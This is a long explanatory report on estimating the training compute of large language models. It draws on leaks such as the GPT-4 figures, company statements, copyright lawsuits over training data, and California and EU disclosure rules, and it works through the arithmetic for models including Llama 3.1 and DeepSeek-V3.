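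OpenAI and Anthropic both cited safety as a reason for withholding training details, but they meant different things by it. OpenAI's Sutskever was concerned about people misusing powerful models. Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it could point to its decision to use the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before offering it to the public, which probably hurt it commercially. By the time Claude 2 came out, Anthropic was also selling its models in competition with OpenAI and Google. It then had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the figures, so their absence is not evidence of which mattered more.

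## Leaks and informal statements as sources of training figures since 2023

Ten days after OpenAI launched GPT-4 without disclosing its size, the news site Semafor, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the company's history, reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. In June 2023 George Hotz, a hacker who founded a self-driving company, described it as a mixture of experts with eight parts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were sharing such information but didn't want to say it openly, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

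The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account on 10 July. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, credited "many sources" but named none. The free part of their article gives only the model's size, more than 1 trillion parameters. The details were for paying subscribers but soon leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin, so most people who use them are relying on copies.

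According to the copies, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of which process each token, so about 280 billion parameters are active for each token. The copies give a training data figure of 13 trillion tokens. This includes repeats, which belong in a compute estimate because each pass over the same text takes as much arithmetic as the first. *GPT-4*, a reference page on the website LifeArchitect, estimates 16 trillion tokens, which would raise the compute by nearly a quarter. According to the repost in Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, training used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% utilisation, for a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of $63 million.

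### Two calculations from one account

With these details, outsiders could use both formulas. From parameters and tokens:

6 × (280 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

From hardware, taking the middle of each range and the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 312 trillion FLOP per second × 34% = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

The ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25. The two methods agree more closely here than they did for T5, where they differed by about 23% even with Google's own records.

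The agreement is weak confirmation because both sets of inputs come from one account and may not be independent of each other. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 6.1 × 10^25 in 90. Dividing the leaked total by these figures gives 32% and 35%, almost exactly the leaked utilisation range. Someone probably calculated the utilisation from the total, much as Patterson and colleagues calculated GPT-3's training time. If so, the hardware calculation necessarily reproduces that total.

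A later article from the same firm strengthens this suspicion. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) kept the total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the training time of 90 to 100 days but reduced the number of chips to about 20,000, which would require utilisation of 40 to 44%. The $63 million also looks derived. It comes to just over $1 per A100-hour, which is probably an assumed rental price rather than a figure from OpenAI's accounts.

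Other evidence gives the leaked figures only limited support. Hotz's figure supports the total number of parameters, but the compute formula uses the number of active parameters. The start-up Inflection said its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, and it had published a figure of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for that model's predecessor. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as its predecessor, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to the leaked total, but Inflection may have relied on the same leak. Cost estimates are harder to compare. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates that GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars to develop, based partly on leaks suggesting that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. This estimate covers all of the model's development, so it is consistent with a much cheaper final training run.

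### How the leak became data

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, calculated from the number of chips and the training time. It describes its evidence as "secondhand reporting" and gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry. That label means a 90% chance that the figure is within a factor of 31 of the truth, which would be a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The label reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label implies.

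People tend to drop such warnings when they reuse the number. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) took a figure of 57 million chip-hours for GPT-4 from Epoch AI's database, which equals 25,000 chips running for 95 days. They estimated that training used 32.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about 25 times as much as GPT-3, and emitted 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including emissions from making the hardware. Without the leak, they could not have made the emissions estimate that Luccioni had found missing in 2023.

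Morand and colleagues call multiplying the number of chips by training time their most reliable method because the inputs come from the papers that introduced the models. They illustrate the method with GPT-4, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives neither input. A reader who did not check the database would have no reason to suspect that the figures were leaked.

Other publications draw on the leak more directly. *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024), a legal paper, credits Patel and Wong by name for the figure of 13 trillion tokens. Lee (2025) at Epoch AI used the estimate as a unit of measurement in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculating that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. An error in the leak would change that count in proportion.

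### Nvidia's 1.8-trillion-parameter model

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced the Blackwell generation of chips in March 2024, the company used the training of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example. ETCentric's *GTC* quotes The Verge's summary that this would have taken 8,000 chips of the previous generation, Hopper, and 15 megawatts of power, but only 2,000 Blackwell chips. A recap by the hardware company C&T Solution gives the training time as 90 days in both cases and names the model as GPT-MoE-1.8T (MoE stands for mixture of experts). Nvidia uses the same name on its developer website.

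This allows a third calculation. An H100, the main Hopper chip, can perform up to about 990 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30 to 50% utilisation, 8,000 of them would perform 1.8 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. With 8-bit numbers the result would double. The 16-bit range includes the leaked total for GPT-4.

Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) suggested that Huang had accidentally revealed the size of OpenAI's model. Some people at Nvidia may well have known the size, since OpenAI trained on Nvidia's chips. But the slides described what a hypothetical Hopper cluster would need and did not identify the model as GPT-4. They also came eight months after the SemiAnalysis article, so whoever prepared them could have borrowed a figure already widely known in the industry. The slides make the 1.8 trillion figure somewhat more believable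 but add no information about active parameters or tokens.

### PaLM 2

CNBC's figures for PaLM 2, from internal Google documents, were 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (340 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^12) = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 2.9 times PaLM's total. CNBC's leaked numbers are consistent with the comparisons with PaLM that Google had already published. A reader's notes on Google's report, in the forum post *Link PaLM 2 technical report*, describe Google as closely following Chinchilla's approach, but the leaked numbers imply fewer than 11 tokens per parameter, about half of Chinchilla's ratio.

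Some later accounts of the story introduced errors. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* reported that CNBC had cast doubt on Google's claim to have used a smaller dataset, but Google had claimed a smaller model and a larger dataset. *The Memo* (2023), a newsletter, listed both numbers as "confirmed by CNBC", although CNBC could only report what the documents contained and only Google could confirm it. The newsletter also compared PaLM 2's size with Semafor's figure of 1 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which most people abandoned two months later.

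### What companies let slip

Companies sometimes disclose training figures informally. In early 2025, Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, after he published an article about its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mollick then added a note saying that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

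The first part sets an upper limit, and the second allows a rough estimate. If Anthropic spent $30 million and paid $2 an hour for each H100, it had 15 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation would be about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the price, the utilisation and "a few" are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 and lists 3.4 × 10^25. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the cost of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet in similar terms. Epoch AI also based its estimate for Mistral Large on a known training cost, combined with a French cloud company's prices.

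Elon Musk's company xAI has said more about its training runs. Epoch AI estimated 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 from training time, available hardware and statements by Musk and the company. Epoch AI classes both estimates as high-precision and its GPT-4 estimate as low-precision. In its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 is the first model estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 may have been first, but a company that disclosed less could have passed that threshold earlier without outsiders being able to tell.

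Musk's statements about size are less useful. He told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That would give Grok 4 about 3 trillion, but *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a newsletter article, gives it 1.7 trillion. Neither figure is an active parameter count, which the formula requires. Grok 5 was also still in training when Musk spoke, and he expected to release it in early 2026. When the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 that July, he promoted it as "an Opus-class model", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. This comparison with Anthropic's Opus models gives no definite indication of how much compute Grok 4.5 took.

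Outsiders had even less information about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in 2026. A contributor to *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, thought about 10^27 FLOP seemed reasonable. The calculation assumed 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation, so it shows only what Anthropic could have done. A later Anthropic statement, which accompanied Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of the company's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP. But in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Mythos to have used more.

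### How far to trust each kind of source

The table ranks these sources from most to least reliable. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows are close.

| Source | Could they know? | What they gain | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, correcting Mollick on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | Looks economical | No contradiction, but no exact figure either |
| Google documents seen by CNBC | Yes, if the documents were final | A news story | None beyond Google's earlier comparisons, which mostly fit |
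| Unnamed sources of Patel and Wong on GPT-4 | Some probably could | Subscriptions for SemiAnalysis | Total size has some support; active parameters and tokens have none |
| Nvidia's slides | Possibly | Chip sales | Nvidia's slides never named GPT-4 |
| Musk on the size of Grok models | Yes | Investment and publicity | Conflicting figure for Grok 4 |
| Forum estimate for Claude Mythos | No | Little | None |

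Musk's figure ranks below CNBC's, even though he was in a position to know the answer, because he was talking to investors about a future product, whereas Anthropic was correcting an outsider about a finished one. None of these figures has been fully confirmed by the developer. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, since a company that refuses to discuss a model's size will usually ignore wrong guesses as well as right ones. OpenAI issued no statement on Hotz's claim, and probably would have stayed silent even if he had been wrong by a factor of ten.

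### Why famous models get more leaks

SemiAnalysis could charge for GPT-4's details because so many people wanted them. More investors, suppliers and staff who move to rivals might also talk about a famous model, and more readers will notice when two accounts conflict. Epoch AI published a whole article, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, comparing two models for which OpenAI had published no training compute totals. Few people would do this for a mid-sized model from a lesser-known company. Epoch AI had a compute figure for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023.

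Even a well-known model's training details may not leak, however. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the only OpenAI model among them with an estimate calculated from reported hardware. Epoch AI inferred the compute for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from their test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave no figure for o1, o3 or the video generator Sora. When it later looked for hardware evidence on GPT-4.5, it had to combine satellite images with a third party's estimate. It arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, a more than fourfold range in chip-time.

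## Copyright lawsuits and silence about training data since 2023

Copyright lawsuits have mostly revealed where developers got their training text, whereas leaks mostly revealed numbers, such as GPT-4's size. The lawsuits also gave developers a reason to stop describing their training text. In March 2023, Ben Schmidt suspected that OpenAI was hiding its data partly to make lawsuits harder. Later evidence supports his suspicion about data sources, at least for Meta.

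### From Llama 1 to Llama 2

Meta's first two Llama papers came out five months apart. In February 2023, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) listed seven sources of training data, with each one's share of the training mix, its size on disk and how many times the model went through it. Two-thirds of the mix came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Books supplied 4.5%, or about 63 billion of the 1.4 trillion tokens.

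Some of these books were out-of-copyright works from Project Gutenberg. The rest came from Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 books that had been copied from a pirate site and that anyone could download. Touvron and colleagues presented their use of publicly available data as an advantage over other developers' use of private or undocumented data, such as data labeled "Books – 2TB".

In July, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the new model's data as "a new mix of publicly available online data". It said that the data contained nothing from Meta's products and that Meta had tried to remove sites holding a lot of personal information, but it named no source.

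| Largest model | Llama 1 (February 2023) | Llama 2 (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Seven, with the share and size of each | "A new mix of publicly available online data" |
| Parameters | 65.2 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Hardware | 2,048 A100s for about 21 days | 1.72 million A100-hours |
| Compute from the parameter formula | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

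Only the first row got worse. Outsiders could still calculate Llama 2's training compute from its parameters and tokens, then check the result against an estimate based on the hardware. The two methods agree if the chips ran at about 43% utilisation for Llama 2 and 47% for Llama 1, both of which are normal rates.

### Why a dataset's name is a legal risk

An author who sues an AI company in the United States has to make a plausible case that the company copied their book. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, and a model's answers rarely show that a book was copied. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a brief in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. OpenAI benefits from a low number, but if this one is even roughly right, most rightsholders would never learn from a chatbot that a company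 had used their work.

When a developer names a public dataset, copyright holders can download it and search for their own titles. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta in July 2023, shortly before Llama 2 came out. Their complaint cited Meta's LLaMA paper, which mentioned the Books3 dataset.

The potential cost is large because US law allows damages for each work, from $750 up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement described below, the range is about $360 million to $72 billion.

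When a developer names its sources, other people can also rebuild the dataset and run into the same copyright problems. *RedPajama* (2024) recreated Llama 1's training data from Meta's description. The dataset originally included Books3, which was later taken down "due to copyright issues".

Describing training data vaguely reduces a developer's legal risk but does not eliminate it. OpenAI had not disclosed the origin of GPT-3's Books2 dataset, but it had published the dataset's size. Authors who sued the company in June 2023 used that figure to estimate that Books2 contained about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered so many.

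### Kadrey v. Meta

In January 2024 Meta admitted in court that it had used parts of Books3 to train both Llama 1 and Llama 2. The Llama 1 paper had named Books3 as a source, but the Llama 2 paper described its training data more vaguely and did not name it.

Emails that the court unsealed in early 2025 are the most direct evidence of a motive. They concerned Library Genesis, or LibGen, another pirate library. According to TechCrunch, a Meta product manager listed ways to reduce the company's legal exposure, including not disclosing that Meta had trained on LibGen.

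Meta won the main argument in June 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training Llama on 13 authors' books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The authors had offered no evidence of harm to the market for their books (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). A year later they asked the judge for permission to appeal, arguing that other courts had already ruled differently on the question (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

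In the remaining claim, the authors accuse Meta of distributing pirated books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload pieces of it to others. Meta argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, was still producing new details in October 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) describes an order in this case and four related ones that requires Meta to name the people who approved downloads from LibGen and from Anna's Archive, a larger pirate collection. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated material that it deleted around 13 July 2023, within days of the authors' suit.

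Nine terabytes isn't a reliable guide to the amount of training data, because book files can contain scanned pages and pictures as well as text. Companies also don't train on everything they download, and the same order requires Meta to say what it did with works it never used for training.

Developers' answers about training data can be incomplete even under court supervision. In one of the related cases, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this seemed "rather fanciful" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*).

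### The suits against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. A federal court in New York is now handling that suit together with others by authors and news publishers. Court papers from 2024 showed that OpenAI had stopped training on Books1 and Books2 in late 2021 and deleted both in mid-2022. The deletion came before any author had sued OpenAI over books, but outsiders can no longer examine the data, which OpenAI had declined to describe in 2020.

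By November 2026, the news publishers, who say OpenAI infringed copyright in 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main questions without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI was citing 20 outside briefs in its support, including one from the US government.

The two sides filed their opposing briefs on 23 October. The publishers' brief ran to 76 pages, but PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) notes that the public version has redactions and the full text is under seal. OpenAI's brief is also redacted, with its full text under seal. Lawyers and judges may therefore know a good deal about OpenAI's training data that nobody else can use.

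### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The following summer Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them through pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them.

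A second judge gave final approval to the Anthropic copyright settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November.

Alsup's ruling made it riskier for developers to disclose where they got a dataset than to disclose that they trained on it. Courts ruled for both Meta and Anthropic on training itself, leaving a claim in each case about how the company had obtained or shared the books. A developer could therefore feel fairly safe saying that it trains on books and still have good reason not to say where it got them.

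### Did lawsuits cause the secrecy?

Copyright lawsuits probably did lead Meta to disclose less about its data sources. The company named Books3 as a source and was sued partly as a result, and an employee proposed staying silent about LibGen as a legal precaution. The Llama 2 paper appeared so soon after the Kadrey suit that Meta may have been reacting to the general risk of being sued, since artists had sued Stability AI in January 2023 and authors had sued OpenAI in June.

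OpenAI has also resisted disclosure that would help people sue. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company's copyright policy counsel urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell rightsholders whether a training set included their works.

But companies were vague about data before these cases. In 2020, OpenAI did not disclose where its book datasets came from, and in February 2023 Touvron and colleagues complained about undocumented data. Competition gives companies a separate reason to hide the same facts. When xAI challenged a California disclosure law, discussed below, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

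IBM is the clearest counterexample. It operates under the same copyright law, yet Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that it was the only one of 13 companies to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. IBM also let outside parties such as auditors see the data. From such differences, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that disclosure mainly reflects how much a company cares about transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry.

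That conclusion may go too far, because some companies face more legal pressure than others. A company that has avoided pirated books risks much less by describing its data. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which may want assurance that a model won't bring them legal trouble, so disclosure could help it win customers. Its example shows that copyright law doesn't force every developer into silence, but it is weak evidence of what a developer that has downloaded LibGen would do.

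Other companies seem to have withheld hardware figures and model sizes because of competition rather than legal risk. Meta kept publishing parameter counts and chip-hours even while authors were suing it and it was being vague about its data.

### How the token count disappeared too

Silence about data matters for compute estimates mainly because developers usually put the token count next to the list of sources, so when they cut that passage to a few general phrases, the count is often lost too. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the training data for its Claude 4 models, which lists a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors and users, and data generated by Anthropic, but gives no amounts.

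Copyright concerns don't require developers to withhold the total number of training tokens. Meta's figure for Llama 2, two trillion tokens, doesn't identify any book, website or publisher. The Books2 argument shows that the size of a single dataset can hint at its origin, but a total that combines web pages, code, books and other sources is of almost no use to a lawyer. It is more useful to a competitor, who could combine it with the parameter count to work out the training compute and how much data the developer chose to use per parameter.

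### What California requires

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the training data for generative AI systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, and the number of data points. The requirement to report data points could have produced token counts, but the law allows developers to give general ranges.

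OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems at once. It gives the amount of training data as "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content" and names no dataset.

Anthropic's filing is longer but gives an even less useful number, "billions of tokens", which could also describe GPT-3's 300 billion. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, estimates that Anthropic's figure is too low by a factor of 10,000 to a million. The filing was probably AI-generated, since a detection program classified all of it as such and its file title still contained the word "DRAFT".

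Johnston also notes that Anthropic's filing mentioned neither the pirated books exposed in Bartz nor the company's programme of buying and scanning printed books. Both were already public, so omitting them kept nothing secret. The omissions therefore look more like a habit of saying as little as possible than a careful defence against new lawsuits.

Other developers may follow these examples. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thought many had been waiting to see what the largest companies filed and would base their own approach on those filings.

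The disclosure law sets no penalties, but the state can probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law. xAI is trying to overturn the disclosure law as compelled speech. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and an appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from, and neither side's case depends on compute.

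### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), its stated aims are to make training data more transparent and to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The Commission published a standard form for the summary in July 2025, and on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the requirement. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July, just before then.

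For text, the form offers three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Kieran Maynard, who maintains a dataset of these summaries, explains that the Commission wanted to inform the public without making companies reveal trade secrets.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the largest size option for text, images, audio and video. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl. The form asks for the most relevant domain names that OpenAI's crawler visited, but OpenAI listed only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources".

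*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the EU's form for summarizing training data asks for them. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and the EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies are complying.

The table shows the amount of text or other data stated in some of the filings.

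| Filing | Amount stated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, California, all systems | "Trillions of tokens", including images, audio and video |
| Anthropic, California, all Claude models | "Billions of tokens" |
| OpenAI, EU, GPT-6 Astra | More than 10 trillion text tokens |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), EU, Grok 4.5 | More than 10 trillion text tokens |
| Microsoft, EU, Phi-4 models | 1 billion to 10 trillion text tokens |

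A reader cannot recover a token count from any of these. The middle EU range spans a factor of 10,000, so GPT-3, Llama 1 and Llama 2 would all fall inside it, and the top range has no upper limit. Maynard compared 11 summaries, in which six models were in the top range and five in the middle one.

The top range suggests only a loose minimum, because companies report the size of the training data on the form, and this can differ from the number of tokens the model processed. Meta trained Llama 1 on Wikipedia about 2.5 times over, but on only 64% of the GitHub code in its dataset. Companies may also leave out datasets that keep changing.

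If GPT-6 Astra processed at least 10 trillion text tokens, its training took at least 6 × 10^13 FLOP per active parameter. Calculating the total requires the number of active parameters, which the form has no field for.

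## Open-weight developers as a public source of training figures since 2023

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, including the active parameters that the EU's form leaves out. The files also show the architecture, but not how much text the developer trained on, how many chips it used or for how long. Outsiders can therefore calculate training compute only if the developer publishes more than the weights.

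Several open-weight developers have published training figures since 2023. The most complete came from Meta, for Llama 3.1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are the best public evidence of how companies now train large models, but both companies have since disclosed less.

### What the weights reveal

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to show how the count works. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, is a mixture of experts with 61 layers. Each layer has 385 experts, and an expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers:

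3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66 million parameters per expert

385 experts × 61 layers × 66 million ≈ 1.55 trillion parameters

The experts contain nearly all of the 1.6 trillion parameters that DeepSeek states. Each token passes through only seven experts per layer, which total about 28 billion parameters across all layers. Attention and other parts of the model account for the rest of the 49 billion active parameters. An outsider could get the same numbers from the downloaded files alone.

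The number of training tokens cannot be determined from a model's published weights. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists three models with 8 billion parameters each. DatologyAI trained its model on 1 trillion tokens, Meta used 15 trillion and Alibaba 36 trillion, so training compute ranges from 4.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is too low for all three. Companies train small models on many more tokens than that ratio suggests because small models are cheaper to run.

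### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with a long paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model isn't a mixture of experts, so all 405 billion parameters are active, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. Meta probably used the same formula, so the match is no more independent than the one for GPT-3.

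The hardware figures are a better check on the formula's result. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, and its model card gives a total of 30.84 million chip-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the formula's result implies a utilisation of about 35%.

Meta reports 38 to 43%. The difference is small and could arise because Meta's percentages describe how fast the chips worked while training was running, whereas the chip-hours may include time lost to breakdowns. Faulty chips alone interrupted the run 148 times in the period that Meta logged. The hours may also include later stages of training.

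Meta also explained how it chose the model's size. It trained small models with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, found the best balance of parameters and tokens at each budget, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. An estimate based only on the parameter count and Chinchilla's ratio would have been 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the real total. A similar estimate for Gemini Ultra could be wrong by as much, even if Google had published the model's parameter count.

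### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also broke down its chip time by training stage, which few developers do. It trained on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips.

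| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pretraining, so the comparison should use those hours:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion FLOP per second = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed

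3.29 × 10^24 ÷ 9.5 × 10^24 ≈ 35%

Using all 2.788 million hours would give a utilisation of 33%. Both percentages use the 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was about 17%. An outsider who knew the hours and the number format, and assumed the usual utilisation of 30 to 50%, would have estimated 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 to 2.9 times the formula's result.

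DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. It states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, which gives 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, or 54 days on its 2,048 chips. This consistency rules out an arithmetic error but not a false report. The implied speed of about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip is also plausible, since Meta reported 400 trillion on H100s without using the faster 8-bit format.

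### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's cost figure, which became famous as the price of building a leading model, is the company's chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Its report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, and the rental price is not what DeepSeek paid for its cluster.

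The $10,000 for post-training is especially easy to misread because V3 learned to reason partly by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The teacher was a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, and the total doesn't include the cost of training it. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 itself, which started from V3's base model, cost about $294,000. If the earlier teacher cost a similar amount, the total probably omits much more spending on research experiments than on the teacher.

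V3's training cost is more fairly compared with that of Llama 3.1 405B than with another company's whole budget. At the same $2 an hour, Llama's chip time would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3's, and its training took between 11 and 12 times as much compute. At that price, each operation cost about the same in both runs. V3 was cheaper to train because it needed fewer operations, mainly because it uses 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

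### Later reports

Most of the largest open-weight models since then have come from China, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. In the United States, OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and the nonprofit Ai2 publishes OLMo with its data and code. Upstage, a South Korean company, described a more recent model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

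The table shows the training figures these developers have stated. The compute column is 6 × active parameters × pretraining tokens, so it leaves out reinforcement learning.

| Model | Active / total parameters | Pretraining tokens | Formula (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion / same | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta chose simpler methods instead |
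| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 / 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Within 5,000 H800-hours of post-training |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 22 / 235 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 17,920 GPU-hours in a test on the 8B model |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Method, no total |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 5.1 / 117 billion | "Trillions" | – | Method in outline, no separate total |
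| OLMo 3 32B (November 2025) | 32 billion / same | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Data and code; 21 days on 224 GPUs for a later extension |
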